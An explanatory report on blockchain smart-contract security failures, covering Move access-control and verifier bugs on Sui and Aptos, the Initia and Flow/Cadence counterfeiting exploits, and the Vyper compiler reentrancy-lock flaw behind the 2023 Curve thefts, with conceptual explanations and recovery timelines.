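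Any module on the blockchain can call a Move function marked `public`, including a module that an attacker publishes. Only modules in the same package can call a function marked `public(package)`. The developers of Aftermath's MarketMaker, a trading vault, marked an internal function `public` by mistake, and Move enforced the rule as written. In January 2025, OtterSec rated the flaw critical because an attacker could use it to change trade data and balances directly. Attackers have stolen money through similar gaps. Nemo lost $2.6 million in September 2025 after a developer exposed an internal loan function, as The Block's *Nemo Protocol says unaudited code deployment led to $2.6 million exploit* (2025) reports. Typus lost about $3.44 million a month later because a missing assertion let the attacker set prices, according to Halborn's *Explained*.

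A year before the large theft from Cetus, OtterSec found a critical flaw in Cetus's limit orders, a separate product. Users deposited one token and waited to receive another at a price they had set. Until then, anyone could borrow the deposit within a single transaction, provided they repaid it in the token the depositor wanted. The borrower received a hot potato as a receipt, so the transaction could not finish until the repayment function accepted it. The receipt recorded which order the loan came from, but the repayment function did not check this and paid whichever order the borrower named. An attacker could have borrowed 1,000 USDC from a victim's order, repaid the loan in SUI to their own order, and then withdrawn the SUI. Move guaranteed that the borrower called the repayment function, but it did not guarantee that the money reached the right person. Checking that the receipt's order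 number matches the order being repaid fixes the flaw.

In the Navi and Cetus findings, as at Pawtato, every argument had a valid type, but the function failed to check how an argument related to something else. A type can sometimes express that relationship, as `TreasuryCap<GOLD>` does for a currency. This is harder when the relationship is between two individual objects, such as a loan receipt and one of many orders with the same type and pair of tokens. The function then has to compare the two objects' identifiers at runtime.

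### Genuine capabilities in the wrong hands

At each step of the Pawtato theft, the type system proved that the attacker's capability was real, and Sui's ownership check proved that it belonged to the attacker. Neither could establish whether Pawtato's package should have issued the `NewAdminCap` to the attacker. The only safeguard against wrongly issuing it was the code of the function that issued it.

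Other programs have carelessly given out kinds of authority that don't involve an `UpgradeCap`. G2MU warns in *Move Smart Contract Access Control* that developers may accidentally return a capability from a public function. According to Maverick Security Research, MoveBit found in April 2023 that SuiPad had left test functions in its program that anyone could run to gain administrator rights.

A capability can also outlast the reason for issuing it. If an administrator leaves a project, nobody can delete the `AdminCap` from that person's account. Sui therefore advises developers who need to withdraw permissions to keep a register of valid capabilities, or a version number that they can change to invalidate old ones. Every privileged function then has to check the register or version number, which brings back the kind of check that a developer can forget. In an example from G2MU, a program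 that handles price feeds kept a list of active assistants, but one function accepted any capability of the right type without checking the list. Assistants could still create new feeds after the administrators had revoked their rights.

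## Two flaws in the verifier that checks Move programs

The Cetus and Pawtato thefts exploited faults in the contracts and did not break Move's own rules. In the spring of 2023, two security firms found faults in the bytecode verifier, the component that enforces those rules. One flaw let an attacker hide part of a program from the verifier, and the other let a tiny program keep the verifier running forever. Developers fixed both before any known theft.

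### How the verifier works

A blockchain node applies the verifier to a program's bytecode before the program can run. Blackshear, Nowacki and colleagues point out in *The Move Borrow Checker* (2022) that a contract must tolerate an attacker's code running alongside it. So even a flawless contract is safe only if the verifier also checks the attacker's program.

Zellic's *The Billion Dollar Bug* lists about a dozen checks, known as passes, which run in a fixed order and stop at the first error. The early ones are simple. They look for duplicate entries, for example, or for a type that contains itself. Later passes analyse the instructions inside each function, and two of these matter here:

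- The locals safety pass tracks whether each variable holds a value. It rejects a function that uses an empty variable. It also rejects one that discards a value without the `drop` ability, either by overwriting the variable or by returning while the value is still in it.
- The reference safety pass tracks references, which let code read or change a value without moving it. It rejects a function that moves a value while a reference to it is still in use. Otherwise someone could pay with a coin and then use a leftover reference to take the money back.

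Functions contain jumps, so the verifier first builds a control flow graph, which records the instructions that can follow each instruction. An ordinary instruction leads to the next one in line, a branch can lead to either of two places, and nothing follows a return.

The verifier uses abstract interpretation because it cannot try every possible input. It works through the instructions with a short description in place of each real value. The locals safety pass describes a variable as Available if it certainly holds a value, Unavailable if it certainly does not, and MaybeAvailable if that depends on the path the program took.

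Take a function that borrows money and repays it, possibly several times. Each loan comes with a receipt that has no `drop` ability, and the function keeps the receipt in a variable called `r`. Real bytecode would need more instructions, but four are enough to show the method:

| Position | Instruction | What can follow | State of `r` beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Take out a loan and put the receipt in `r` | 1 | Unavailable |
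| 1 | Pass the receipt in `r` to the repayment function | 2 | Available |
| 2 | If there is more to borrow, go to 0; otherwise go to 3 | 0 or 3 | Unavailable |
| 3 | Return | Nothing | Unavailable |

The variable `r` starts empty. Instruction 0 fills it and instruction 1 empties it again. The branch at 2 can lead back to 0, so the verifier compares the state arriving from 2 with the one it has already recorded for 0. `r` is Unavailable in both, so the verifier does not analyse the loop again, even if the program will run it a thousand times. At the return, `r` is empty, so no receipt is lost and the verifier accepts the function.

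Now suppose the branch mistakenly leads back to instruction 1 instead of 0. The verifier has recorded `r` as Available before instruction 1, but `r` is Unavailable coming from the branch, so the verifier merges the two states into MaybeAvailable. Since the recorded state has changed, the verifier analyses instruction 1 again. This time it rejects the function, because there would be no receipt to pass on the second time round the loop.

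If a function has no errors, the analysis continues until it reaches a fixed point, where no recorded state changes. The locals safety pass always reaches one because merging can change a variable's state at a given instruction only once, to MaybeAvailable, and nothing changes it back.

The method follows every path in the graph, including paths that no real input would trigger, so it rejects some harmless programs. But a single analysis covers every possible run of the function, provided the graph is complete.

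### The missing edge

Mysten Labs, which develops Sui, hired Zellic to review the verifier before Sui's main network opened. The flaw Zellic reported on March 25, 2023 was in a library that the verifier depends on. Every Move blockchain used that library, including Aptos, Starcoin and 0L.

The library contained a small function that listed the instructions that could follow a given one. Move stores an instruction's position as a 16-bit number, which cannot exceed 65,535. Adding 1 to 65,535 to find the next position would overflow, so a developer had made the function stop early at that position and return an empty list.

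An empty list is correct if the last instruction is a return, but if it is a jump, the graph should have an edge to the jump's target. In a function of the maximum length, a little over 65,500 instructions, that edge was missing. Unless another path led to the target, the verifier never analysed the code there, even though the program still jumped to it when it ran.

In the faulty version of the loan example, the verifier detects the mistake only because the edge from instruction 2 to instruction 1 brings in a second, conflicting state. Without that edge, instruction 1 would have a single recorded state, Available, and the verifier would accept the function.

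This happened despite a mathematical proof. In 2022, Blackshear and colleagues formalised the reference safety analysis and proved, among other things, that programs which pass it never use a reference to a value that no longer exists. Their definition of which instruction can follow which was correct, but the proof was about a model of the verifier, and the mistake was in the code that built the graph. It was added to that code on October 6, 2022, a few months after the paper appeared.

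### Why flash loans were exposed

A flash loan is a loan without collateral that the borrower must repay within the same transaction. A lender can safely offer one to a stranger because, if the borrower cannot repay, the nodes undo the whole transaction, including the loan.

Lenders on Move blockchains commonly enforce repayment by giving the borrower a hot potato as a receipt, as Cetus did in its limit orders. Only the lender's module can destroy the receipt, in a repayment function that first collects the coins and a fee, so the lender does not need a separate check at the end of the transaction.

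This arrangement depends on the locals safety pass. In code that the pass had not analysed, a borrower could overwrite the receipt, finish the transaction normally and keep the coins. Zellic concluded that the flaw would have broken almost all the flash loans then in use on Move blockchains. A lender could have lost money even if its own code was correct, whereas Cetus's developers had caused the fault in their limit orders.

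The hidden code could also break the rules on references. Zellic simulated a payment in which the payer handed over a balance, kept a reference to it, and then withdrew the money from the recipient. That put ordinary payments at risk as well as loans.

Some violations would have been harder to exploit. The runtime marks an emptied variable as invalid, so a program that tried to use one would probably have crashed.

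### Optional runtime checks and a quiet repair

Move's runtime had an optional setting, `paranoid_type_checks`, that added security checks while a program ran. In Zellic's tests, these checks always seemed to catch a discarded receipt, so they would have protected flash loans on nodes that had them switched on. They did not stop the simulated payment theft. The runtime also has a rule against moving a value out of a variable while a reference to it exists, but Zellic found a way around that too.

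Mysten Labs fixed Sui's copy of the code on March 30, 2023, five days after the report, without saying what the change was for. The next day, Aptos released an emergency update with no release notes or source code, and Zellic suspects the update contained the same fix. An explicit fix appeared in Aptos's public code on April 10. By then the mistake had been in the shared library for about six months.

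Zellic kept quiet about the flaw to give the other blockchains time to update. This only partly worked, because the repaired code was public and some researchers identified the flaw from the changes and disclosed it. Aptos declined to pay a bounty because Zellic had found the flaw while working for Mysten Labs.

### HamsterWheel

On April 27, 2023, the security firm CertiK reported a flaw that could have stopped Sui altogether, though it would not have let anyone steal money. CertiK's *The HamsterWheel* traces the flaw to a verification pass that Sui had added to Move's standard ones.

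Every object on Sui has a unique identifier. The ID leak pass checks that a program gives each new object a newly created identifier, not one reused from an existing object. The pass marks each variable as Fresh if it holds a new identifier and Other if it holds anything else. When two execution paths meet and a variable's marks differ, the pass marks it as Other.

As in the loan example, the pass must analyse a loop again if merging changes a recorded state. The code decided this by comparing the recorded state with the arriving state, when it should have compared the recorded state with the merged one. The two comparisons disagree in one case out of four:

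| Recorded state | Arriving state | Merged state | Did the record change? | What the code reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Fresh | Fresh | No | No change |
| Fresh | Other | Other | Yes | Change |
| Other | Other | Other | No | No change |
| Other | Fresh | Other | No | Change |

In the last row, the record stays at Other but the code reports a change. The pass then analyses the loop again, arrives at the same two states and reports another change, so it never finishes. CertiK showed that a program of about 100 bytes could trigger this endless loop and occupy all of a validator's available processing time.

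Gas could not help because this program never ran. Sui did limit the work spent on verification, which it counts in units called ticks, but only in certain complicated passes, and the ID leak pass was not one of them.

Sui fixed the flaw on April 28, a day after the report. The new code merges the states first and then compares the result with the old record. Sui also extended the tick limit to every pass, so a validator now refuses to sign a transaction if verification takes too long. The second change is more valuable because it limits the damage from similar mistakes that nobody has found yet.

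CertiK argued that the attack could shut down the whole network and that restarting the validators would not end it. Sui's developers replied that validators could use a deny list to block all transactions that publish or upgrade programs. This would keep the verifier from running on the malicious program, though it would also temporarily stop everyone else from publishing. The developers still gave the flaw their highest rating, "critical", and the Sui Foundation paid CertiK a $500,000 bounty. CoinDesk (2023) confirms that CertiK found the flaw before Sui's main network was live.

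*Verifier Bypass via Package Upgrade* describes another weakness in the ID leak pass. The pass applies its rule only to types that the programmer has declared as objects. Sui used to let developers turn an ordinary type into an object type in a later version of a package, while functions from the old version remained callable. The pass had not applied its rule to that type in the old version, and it did not consider how the two versions could be used together. An attacker could therefore use an old function to forge an object that the new version would accept.

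### A second layer of checks on Aptos

Developers keep finding mistakes in the verifier, partly because Move is still gaining features. *Defense-in-Depth Runtime Safety in Move* (Gao, Grieskamp and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company that develops Aptos, calls static verification "a single point of failure". It describes one mistake that arrived with enums, types whose values can take several forms. The verifier could give two labels to the same place in memory, and so treat two references to one value as references to separate values. A researcher reported the flaw through Aptos's bounty programme, and nobody exploited it on the blockchain. Auditors caught another mistake before release, which would have let a program wrap an uncopyable value inside a small function and then copy the function.

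Aptos now repeats the most important checks while programs run. Gao and colleagues wrote these runtime checks separately from the verifier, so that a mistake in one is unlikely to recur in the other. The runtime checks follow the path a program actually takes, so an edge missing from the verifier's graph cannot make them skip any code. They have stopped several test attacks that got past the verifier.

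The extra checks on types and abilities reduced the number of transactions per second by 28% to 29% on a simulated exchange. Aptos recovers much of the lost speed by exempting its own framework code, which has to pass the compiler's checks as well as the verifier's. It can also postpone the checks and run them on idle processors before it permanently saves a block's results. With both measures, the reduction is about 10%.

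Runtime checks on references are not yet in use. They slow the blockchain by a further 26% to 29%, and Gao and colleagues had not optimised them as of June 2026. The simulated payment theft of 2023 relied on a leftover reference, so protection against that kind of attack still depends mainly on the verifier.

An attacker may also be able to bypass the checks through other parts of the node software. In February 2026, the security firm Hexens reported that Aptos's Move runtime could use out-of-date data from its cache, which stores results temporarily so the node doesn't have to repeat work. According to ThreatCluster's *Aptos Patches Critical Vulnerability in Move VM Threatening $70 Billion*, Hexens's simulated attack succeeded almost 90% of the time using about $3,000 worth of servers. Aptos fixed the flaw within hours and lost no money, but disputed that the attack would work under real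 conditions.

On October 23, 2026, an attacker created unbacked token balances on Initia, another blockchain that uses Move. EconoTimes' *Initia Ties $2.7 Million Exploit to MoveVM Script-Cache Flaw* (2026) reports that Initia blamed a fault in how its Move runtime cached scripts, which let the attacker bypass the runtime's checks. The attacker exchanged the false balances for real assets through bridges, services that hold tokens in reserve on one blockchain and issue matching ones on another. Antipov (2026), in *Хакер нарисовал деньги в блокчейне и забрал реальные $2,7 млн*, cites an estimate by the analytics firm Bitquery that the attacker created $7.48 million in false balances within 13 seconds and turned about $2.73 million of it into real assets. One bridge's USDC reserve fell from $1.09 million to $63 in 36 minutes, before Initia's developers halted the network.

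## The Flow counterfeiting: a value treated as two types at once

Ten months before the attack on Initia, another attacker counterfeited almost 88 billion FLOW, the Flow blockchain's own currency, by copying real tokens. Flow's contract language, Cadence, treats tokens as resources much as Move does, which is supposed to make copying them impossible. The contracts that defined the tokens contained no error. Flow's post-mortem (2026) traces the attack to the Cadence runtime, where one part of the system treated a value as ordinary data and another treated it as an asset.

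### How Cadence holds tokens

Cadence programmers can combine values into either a structure or a resource, according to *Composite Types*, a chapter of the language's manual. When a program assigns one to a variable or passes it to a function, Cadence copies a structure but moves a resource. The manual suggests a structure for describing a division of a company, and a resource for the money the company has given the division to spend.

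The programmer has to show in the code whether a value is being copied or moved. The line `let b = a` copies a structure, while `let b <- a` moves a resource.

A resource can contain other resources, but a structure cannot contain any, because copying the structure would also copy the resource inside it. The attacker found a way around this rule.

Many blockchains record a token as a list of balances inside the token's contract. On Flow, each user's tokens are in the storage area of the user's own account, in a resource called a vault that records an amount. Flow's *Accounts* lists storage as one of the four parts of an account, along with the address, public keys and any deployed contracts. To pay someone, the owner splits off a smaller vault and moves it to the recipient. Because no central list records who owns what, the supply of a token can be trusted only if nobody can copy a vault.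 Blackshear and colleagues compare the equivalent guarantee in Move to the conservation of mass.

### Checks before and during execution

Cadence checks types twice. Before a program runs, it checks static types, the types the code declares. While the program runs, it checks dynamic types, the types the values actually have.

Flow's developers added many of the runtime checks after finding flaws. Flow's *Fixed* (2021), a security notice, describes one such flaw from March 2021. When a program borrowed an object from someone else's account, Cadence checked the declared type but not the type of the object stored there. A user could have exploited this to raise a vault's balance and so create tokens at will. The developers finished a patch within a day of the report. They also added general runtime checks that a value has a suitable type whenever a program transfers it or passes it to a function.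 These checks were meant to stop a value of the wrong type even if nobody knew how it had got in, much as Aptos's second layer of checks does for Move.

Researchers continued to find ways around the resource rules. According to a notice of April 2021, one came from the language's design. Cadence lets a programmer state a condition that must hold when a function finishes, and the condition can refer to the function's result. If the result was a resource, it briefly existed in two places. In June 2022 Flow fixed another duplication flaw, which existed because Cadence had relied only on static checks to prevent contracts from being copied. A year later it fixed four more, all involving resources that a program was destroying. In June 2024 it fixed the type checker, which had stopped too early on one unusual kind of expression and missed a forbidden move.

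### Type confusion

Type confusion occurs when a system treats a value as a different type from the one it has. The consequences depend on how the system handles each type. In Cadence, a value's type determines whether the runtime copies or moves it.

Suppose a vault holding 10 FLOW is hidden inside a value `a` that the program classes as a structure. The line `let b = a` is legal, and it copies everything in `a`, including the vault. There are now two vaults with 10 FLOW each. The owner cannot spend the extra money while the program classes `b` as a structure too, because a program cannot withdraw tokens from a structure. To spend it, the owner needs some other part of the system that uses the actual contents of `b` and accepts it as a resource.

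An attacker therefore had to get a wrongly typed value into the runtime, keep the defensive checks from detecting it, and turn the copy back into a usable resource, and Cadence had a gap that allowed each step.

### The three gaps

The wrongly typed value came in as a transaction argument, which is data that a user sends with a transaction. Cadence checks these arguments on arrival, but it did not fully check attachments. Cadence's *Attachments* explains that an attachment adds new functions to a type, even a type that somebody else wrote. Attachments can also carry their own data. The runtime stored attachments in fields that the original type did not declare, and it never checked that the data inside matched the types the attachment declared. An attacker could have done little with this gap alone, because the defensive checks would have rejected the value when a program tried to use it.

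The defensive checks, however, did not cover certain types built into Cadence. The developers exempted them because only the runtime can create most of those values. But users can create a few of them, including `PublicKey`, which represents a cryptographic key. The attacker declared a value as a `PublicKey` but put a structure containing a resource in its place, and the runtime did not check the structure's contents. Without the attachment gap, this exemption would have been harmless, because a real `PublicKey` contains no resources.

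With these two gaps, the attacker could copy a vault but not spend the copy. Cadence does not let programs convert freely between types, so the copies would have stayed locked inside structures.

The attacker got them out by deploying new contracts. A Cadence contract can have an initialiser that runs once on deployment, like `init` on Sui. According to Cadence's reference documentation, the deployer can supply extra arguments, which Cadence passes to the initialiser. The deploying program treated the attacker's value as a structure, so the runtime copied it. The initialiser checked only the value's dynamic type, which was a resource, and so accepted the copy as a resource. The attacker then had a usable duplicate as well as the original.

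This last gap does not affect an ordinary program, in which static and dynamic types agree. It is nearly the reverse of the March 2021 flaw, in which Cadence checked the declared type and ignored the real one. The initialiser checked only the real type. Either check can pass when the two types contradict each other, so the runtime has to compare them. The developers had added defensive checks in 2021 for arguments to ordinary functions, but had not extended them to contract deployment.

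The attacker deployed more than 40 contracts, and all of them passed Cadence's source code checks. The wrongly typed value was in the data. In April 2026, Flow's *Cadence* (2026) still promoted the language by saying that the most common exploits in blockchain history "simply cannot compile". This is fair for reentrancy, one of the article's examples, but it doesn't apply to an attack on the runtime.

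### Forty-two doublings

The attacker obtained small amounts of 13 tokens and duplicated them 42 times in a row. Each round doubled the previous total, so the whole sequence multiplied every amount by 2⁴², or 4,398,046,511,104. Flow's figure for the counterfeit FLOW is 87,960,930,222.08, which means that the attacker started with 0.02 FLOW:

| Rounds of duplication | FLOW |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 |
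| 10 | 20.48 |
| 20 | 20,971.52 |
| 30 | 21,474,836.48 |
| 42 | 87,960,930,222.08 |

The news site ForkLog gives FLOW's price before the attack as $0.17, so the starting amount was worth about a third of a cent.

Seven other tokens, most of them meant to be worth a dollar each, reached the same total of 87.96 billion. The attacker began with smaller amounts of the more valuable tokens, but 0.00002 of one token representing bitcoin still became almost 88 million, about four times the number of bitcoin that can ever exist.

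The attacker could have doubled the amount only once more, to 175.9 billion. Cadence's usual number type for tokens can hold at most about 184.5 billion, according to Flow's *Values and Types*.

All 13 tokens depended on the same runtime, so an attacker could create billions of counterfeits of a token even if its contract had no errors. In the Cetus theft, Move's rules had at least prevented the attacker from counterfeiting tokens that other developers had defined.

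### Why the supply monitoring stayed silent

Each token's contract keeps a figure called `totalSupply`, which increases when the contract mints new tokens. Flow monitored this figure, but the attacker never used the minting code, so `totalSupply` did not change for any of the 13 tokens and the monitoring raised no alarm. Supply limits that developers had written into their contracts failed for the same reason.

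A monitor that counted the tokens themselves would have detected the counterfeits, but this is laborious on Flow because the vaults are spread over more than ten million accounts. Checking for any single balance larger than `totalSupply` would have been much simpler and might have worked in this case, because for most of the tokens the attacker created far more than the entire legitimate supply. An attacker who made fewer copies would have passed that test. Flow has since promised better detection of supply anomalies, without saying which method it will use.

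About two hours after the attack began, Flow's team noticed the first warning sign, unusual movements of FLOW that coincided with deposits at exchanges. Until then, the activity had looked like a large holder selling. According to ForkLog, a user called Wazz was the first to draw public attention to the attack, reporting that someone had issued and sold 5 million FLOW. Outsiders mistakenly thought stolen private keys were the likely explanation.

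### The halt and the losses

Validators stopped the network two minutes short of six hours after the attacker deployed the first contracts:

| Pacific time, December 26–27, 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:25 | The attacker deploys the first contracts |
| 23:35 | Duplication begins |
| 23:42 | Counterfeit FLOW starts to reach exchanges |
| 00:06 | The attacker begins to move assets to other blockchains |
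| 01:30 | Flow's team notices the first warning |
| 05:21 | The attacker makes a last transfer |
| 05:23 | Validators halt the network |

Flow puts the loss at about $3.9 million. As on Initia, the attacker cashed out through bridges to other blockchains, after trading some of the counterfeits for genuine assets. About 16 million FLOW, for example, became 493 ether on Ethereum.

The loss could have been much larger. The attacker also deposited nearly 24 million counterfeit dollar tokens with a bridge called Celer, along with tokens representing about 147 bitcoin and 2,086 ether. Celer had not completed those transfers, so it released no assets on the other chain. Another 1.09 billion FLOW went to exchanges. Several froze the deposits on arrival, and OKX, Gate.io and MEXC later returned 484 million FLOW, which Flow destroyed.

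The $3.9 million covers only what left Flow through bridges. Everyone who held FLOW also lost money on paper when its price fell by about 40% that day, from $0.17 to $0.10. Counterfeit FLOW was on sale at exchanges by one in the morning, according to Flow's timeline, but the post-mortem does not estimate the losses of buyers there.

### Recovery without a rollback

The halt left the counterfeits in place. The Flow Foundation and the Community Governance Council prepared two plans for removing them. One was a rollback, which would have restored the whole network to its state before the attack.

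A rollback would have cancelled six hours of legitimate transactions too, and exchanges and other blockchains would not have rolled back with it. If a user had moved 100 tokens from Flow to Ethereum that night, the rollback would have returned them to the user's Flow account while the 100 on Ethereum still existed. Flow dropped the plan after consulting exchanges and bridge operators. It has promised to distinguish proposals from final decisions more clearly in any future incident.

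The plan it adopted kept the honest transactions and removed the counterfeits account by account. Investigators had to trace where the tokens had been, because nothing in a copied vault distinguishes it from the original. They drew up a list of about 1,500 addresses and narrowed it to 1,060. Most of these belonged to people who had unknowingly traded ordinary tokens for counterfeit ones, and few belonged to the attacker.

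Validators restarted the Cadence side of the network on December 29 with those accounts frozen. Their owners could see their tokens but not move them, though many got their accounts back within a day. An upgrade then temporarily let the Council remove counterfeit tokens from the frozen accounts and destroy them. Sui's validators had likewise overridden ownership rules after the Cetus theft, but only for two accounts, both belonging to the attacker. The part of Flow that runs Ethereum-style contracts reopened on January 2.

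Flow (2026) announced on January 30 that the Council had destroyed 87.4 billion counterfeit FLOW, more than 99% of the amount the attacker had created. By then, Kraken, Gate.io and Coinbase had fully resumed deposits and withdrawals.

### The four patches

Closing any one of the gaps would have broken this attack. Flow's developers closed all three and added tests:

- Cadence no longer accepts attachments in transaction arguments. It also rejects any structure or similar value with fields that its type does not declare.
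- The defensive checks now apply to built-in types as well. If a program tries to use a resource hidden inside a structure, the runtime aborts the transaction.
- When someone deploys a contract, the declared type of each argument must match the type that the initialiser expects.
- A set of automated tests imitates the attack, so that developers will notice if a later change to Cadence makes it possible again.

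Flow credits Deniz Mert Edincik, who had reported the type confusion of March 2021, with finding the blind spots in the import code and the defensive checks.

The post-mortem describes Cadence 1.8.9 and later versions as patched, but the check on contract deployment came two versions later, according to NewReleases' *github onflow/cadence v1.8.11*, a copy of the developers' release notes. The compiler they were developing for Cadence needed the same check separately, and they added it in January 2026, according to NewReleases' *github onflow/cadence v1.9.5*.

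## The Vyper compiler bug: a safety feature that compiled to nothing useful

On July 30, 2023, attackers took about $70 million from four pools on Curve, an exchange on Ethereum. They used reentrancy, the method of the DAO theft. Curve's developers had written the pools in Vyper, a restricted language with a built-in lock against reentrancy, and the source code included that lock. The fault was in the compiler, which translates source code into bytecode, rather than in a runtime, as in the Flow attack. For about four months in 2021, Vyper's compiler produced faulty locks, and contracts compiled with the affected versions kept them.

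### What Vyper leaves out

Buterin conceived Vyper in 2016, according to *This Is Fine (Until the Grant Runs Out)* (Romanutti, 2026). Its syntax resembles Python's, and it compiles to the same kind of bytecode as Solidity. The Vyper documentation lists the language's aims as security, simplicity and auditability, and adds that "simplicity for the reader matters more than convenience for the writer".

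Vyper's ban on recursion and unlimited loops keeps gas costs predictable. Most of the other omissions are meant to help people who review code:

- Vyper has no modifiers. In Solidity, a programmer can define a check once and attach it to many functions by name. Vyper (2026) objects that a reader then has to look elsewhere to find out what a function does, so Vyper programmers write each check inside the function.
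- Two functions cannot share a name, and nobody can redefine an operator such as `+`.
- Programmers cannot write inline assembly (raw machine instructions), which would bypass the compiler's safety checks.
- Modules that a contract explicitly imports replace class inheritance, which can make it hard to tell which version of a function will run.

The reentrancy lock is an exception to the principle that checks should be visible. The programmer writes `@nonreentrant('lock')` above a function, and the compiler adds the locking code. Solidity programmers can get a similar lock from a library, whose source an auditor can read.

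### How the lock should work

A contract can often avoid reentrancy by updating its records before it calls outside code. Some functions can't do this because they need the result of the outside call first. Vyper has offered a lock for these functions since 2019.

The lock is a value in the contract's permanent storage, normally 0. A protected function first checks that the value is 0, and fails if it is not. It then sets the value to 1, does its work, and sets it back to 0. If outside code calls the function again before the first call finishes, the value is still 1, so the second call fails.

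The word in quotation marks is a key. Functions marked with the same key should share one lock, so that none of them can start while another is running.

Curve's pools needed this because the number of new shares a depositor receives depends on how many already exist. When someone withdrew, the vulnerable pools sent out the ether before they reduced the share count, and sending ether can run code that belongs to the recipient. If a simplified pool starts with 100 ether and 100 shares and has just paid out 90 ether, it holds 10 ether, but its share count is still 100. Anyone who deposited 10 ether at that moment would get 100 new shares instead of 10. The withdrawal and deposit functions therefore had the same key, which was meant to block deposits during a withdrawal.

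### Three releases in July 2021

Ethereum contracts keep their permanent data in numbered slots. The Vyper compiler, rather than the programmer, assigns a slot to each variable and each lock. As the Vyper team explains in its post-mortem, the compiler originally put locks more than 16 million slots away from the variables. In February 2021, the developers moved them to the first free slots after the variables, because smaller slot numbers take up less bytecode.

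Meanwhile, the developers were rewriting the compiler. The old design checked types and generated code in a single pass. ConsenSys Diligence's *Vyper Security Review* (2019) had recommended separating the two jobs, since mixing them made both harder to understand and possibly more error-prone. The team did this in stages over several years, and at one stage two different routines were assigning storage. The dates below come from Vyper's *Release Notes*:

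- **Version 0.2.13, July 6.** A new routine placed the variables and could give a large variable several slots. The old routine still placed the locks, and it assumed that each variable took up one slot. A lock could therefore land on top of a variable.
- **Version 0.2.14, July 20.** The developers made the old routine allow for the variables' sizes. However, it did not count mappings (tables such as a list of balances), while the new routine reserved a slot for each one. If a contract had a number, a mapping and another number, the new routine put them in slots 0, 1 and 2. The old routine counted only the two numbers and put the first lock in slot 2, on top of the second number.
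- **Version 0.2.15, July 23.** One routine now placed everything, starting with the locks, so locks and variables no longer overlapped. But the old routine had kept a record of the keys that already had a slot, and the developers removed that record along with the routine. The compiler now gave every marked function a new slot, whatever its key.

The team withdrew the first two releases. A user had reported the problem in 0.2.14 after tests failed on code from Yearn, an investment service. In that code, the withdrawal lock and the management fee were both in slot 46. Nobody reported a problem with the locks in 0.2.15, and the flaw remained in 0.2.16 and 0.3.0.

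### One key, two locks

BlockSec's *Curve Incident* (2024) demonstrates the flaw with a contract that has one variable and two functions, both marked `@nonreentrant('lock')`. BlockSec compiled it with version 0.2.16 and found that the first function checked slot 0 and the second checked slot 1. The rest of the table follows from the rules in the post-mortem:

| Item | Slot in 0.2.12 | Slot in 0.2.15, 0.2.16 and 0.3.0 | Slot in 0.3.1 |
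|---|---|---|---|
| Lock that the first function checks | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lock that the second function checks | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Variable | 0 | 2 | 1 |

In a contract compiled with a flawed version, slot 0 holds a 1 while the first function is running. If outside code calls the first function again, the lock stops the call, but if it calls the second function, that function checks slot 1, which holds a 0, and runs.

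The faulty lock could therefore still prevent repeated calls to a single function, like those used in the DAO theft, but it did not protect one function from another, which is the only purpose of the keys.

### An "optimization bug"

None of the compiler's tests had one function call another with the same key, so the tests continued to pass.

The developers did notice a symptom. Version 0.2.16 added an option to print the slot of each item in storage, but the printout had only one entry for each key, so each new lock with the same key overwrote the previous lock's entry. For BlockSec's contract, it would have shown the lock in slot 1, the variable in slot 2 and nothing in slot 0. The compiler seemed to be wasting slot 0, but the first function was using it.

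The developer who removed the apparent gaps therefore wrote that this was "not a semantic bug but an optimization bug". The change gave each key a single slot but recorded the slot's location only for the first function that used the key, so the compiler crashed on contracts in which several functions shared a key. A second change fixed this by giving all those functions the same slot location. It also added the missing test, which checks that a call from one function to another with the same key fails.

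Both changes appeared in version 0.3.1 on December 1, 2021. The release notes listed them in one line, "Fix allocation of unused storage slots". By its own account, the team did not realise what the bug meant for contracts already in use, and it did not warn their developers. OSV's *GHSA-5824-cm3x-3c38* (2023), the security advisory for the flaw, dates from August 9, 2023, more than 20 months after the fix and ten days after the thefts.

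A corrected compiler does not fix contracts already on the blockchain, because they keep the bytecode they were deployed with. According to Unlock Blockchain, the security firm Ancilia counted 460 contracts that used the lock and were compiled with one of the three flawed versions.

Most of these were probably not worth attacking. An attacker needed a function that called outside code before updating its records, and a second function with the same key that relied on those records. Curve's ether pools had both. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026) notes that Curve deployed the code behind three of the four pools on July 26, 2021, less than three days after Vyper published version 0.2.15. That code remained in use for two years.

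### The thefts and the race to stop them

The first theft, at 13:10 UTC, took about $11 million from a pool that traded ether against a token called pETH. Chen's *Vyper hack timeline* describes how a group of researchers found the cause. They could not understand how the attacker had entered the deposit function from the withdrawal function, since both had the same lock. When they decompiled the pool's bytecode, they saw that one function checked slot 0 and the other slot 2. They confirmed the flaw with a two-function test contract much like BlockSec's. They identified the affected versions of Vyper within two hours of the first theft, but attackers drained two more pools that afternoon.

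A fourth pool, which held ether and Curve's own token, CRV, was also vulnerable. Curve had no way to pause it, so white hats started preparing to empty it and keep the money safe. But rumours were spreading, and at about 16:00 the group decided to publish the affected versions, warning other projects but also showing attackers where to look. Shortly after 19:00, someone else drained the pool, using a different method from the researchers'. Chen argues that another half hour could have saved $18 million.

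Sources disagree about the total stolen. Blockworks' *Curve suffers $70M exploit, but damage contained* gives more than $70 million, and FXStreet's *Curve Finance recovers $51 million from recent hack* (2023) gives $73.5 million. Unlock Blockchain reported more than $47 million, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2023) reported $52 million the day after the thefts.

By August 7, the attackers had returned about $53 million, or 73% of what they stole, according to *Curve Finance Recovers over 70% of Hacked Funds* (Kirui, 2023). Automated traders had also taken money from the damaged pools, so even full repayment by the attackers would have left depositors short. CryptoPotato reports that Curve's community voted in December 2023 to compensate depositors with CRV worth $42 million. Depositors also received $7.2 million in ether that white hats had recovered.

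### Correct source code, faulty bytecode

An auditor who read the source of a Curve pool would have seen the lock correctly applied to the functions that needed it. Vyper's restrictions had made the source easy to review, but the blockchain ran bytecode that behaved differently from the source. BlockSec considers this the first compiler bug to cause a major financial loss on a blockchain.

Runtime Verification's *End-to-End Formal Verification of Ethereum 2.0 Deposit Smart Contract* describes an earlier project to prove an important Vyper contract correct. The firm worked from the compiled bytecode so that it would not have to trust the compiler, and found several critical compiler bugs in the process.

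Chen doubts that the Curve flaw called for formal verification, since an ordinary test could have caught it. A test of the compiler could have done so, and the one Vyper added in version 0.3.1 was short. But that test would not have helped a project that had already deployed a faulty lock. The project would have needed to run a similar test on its own compiled contract.

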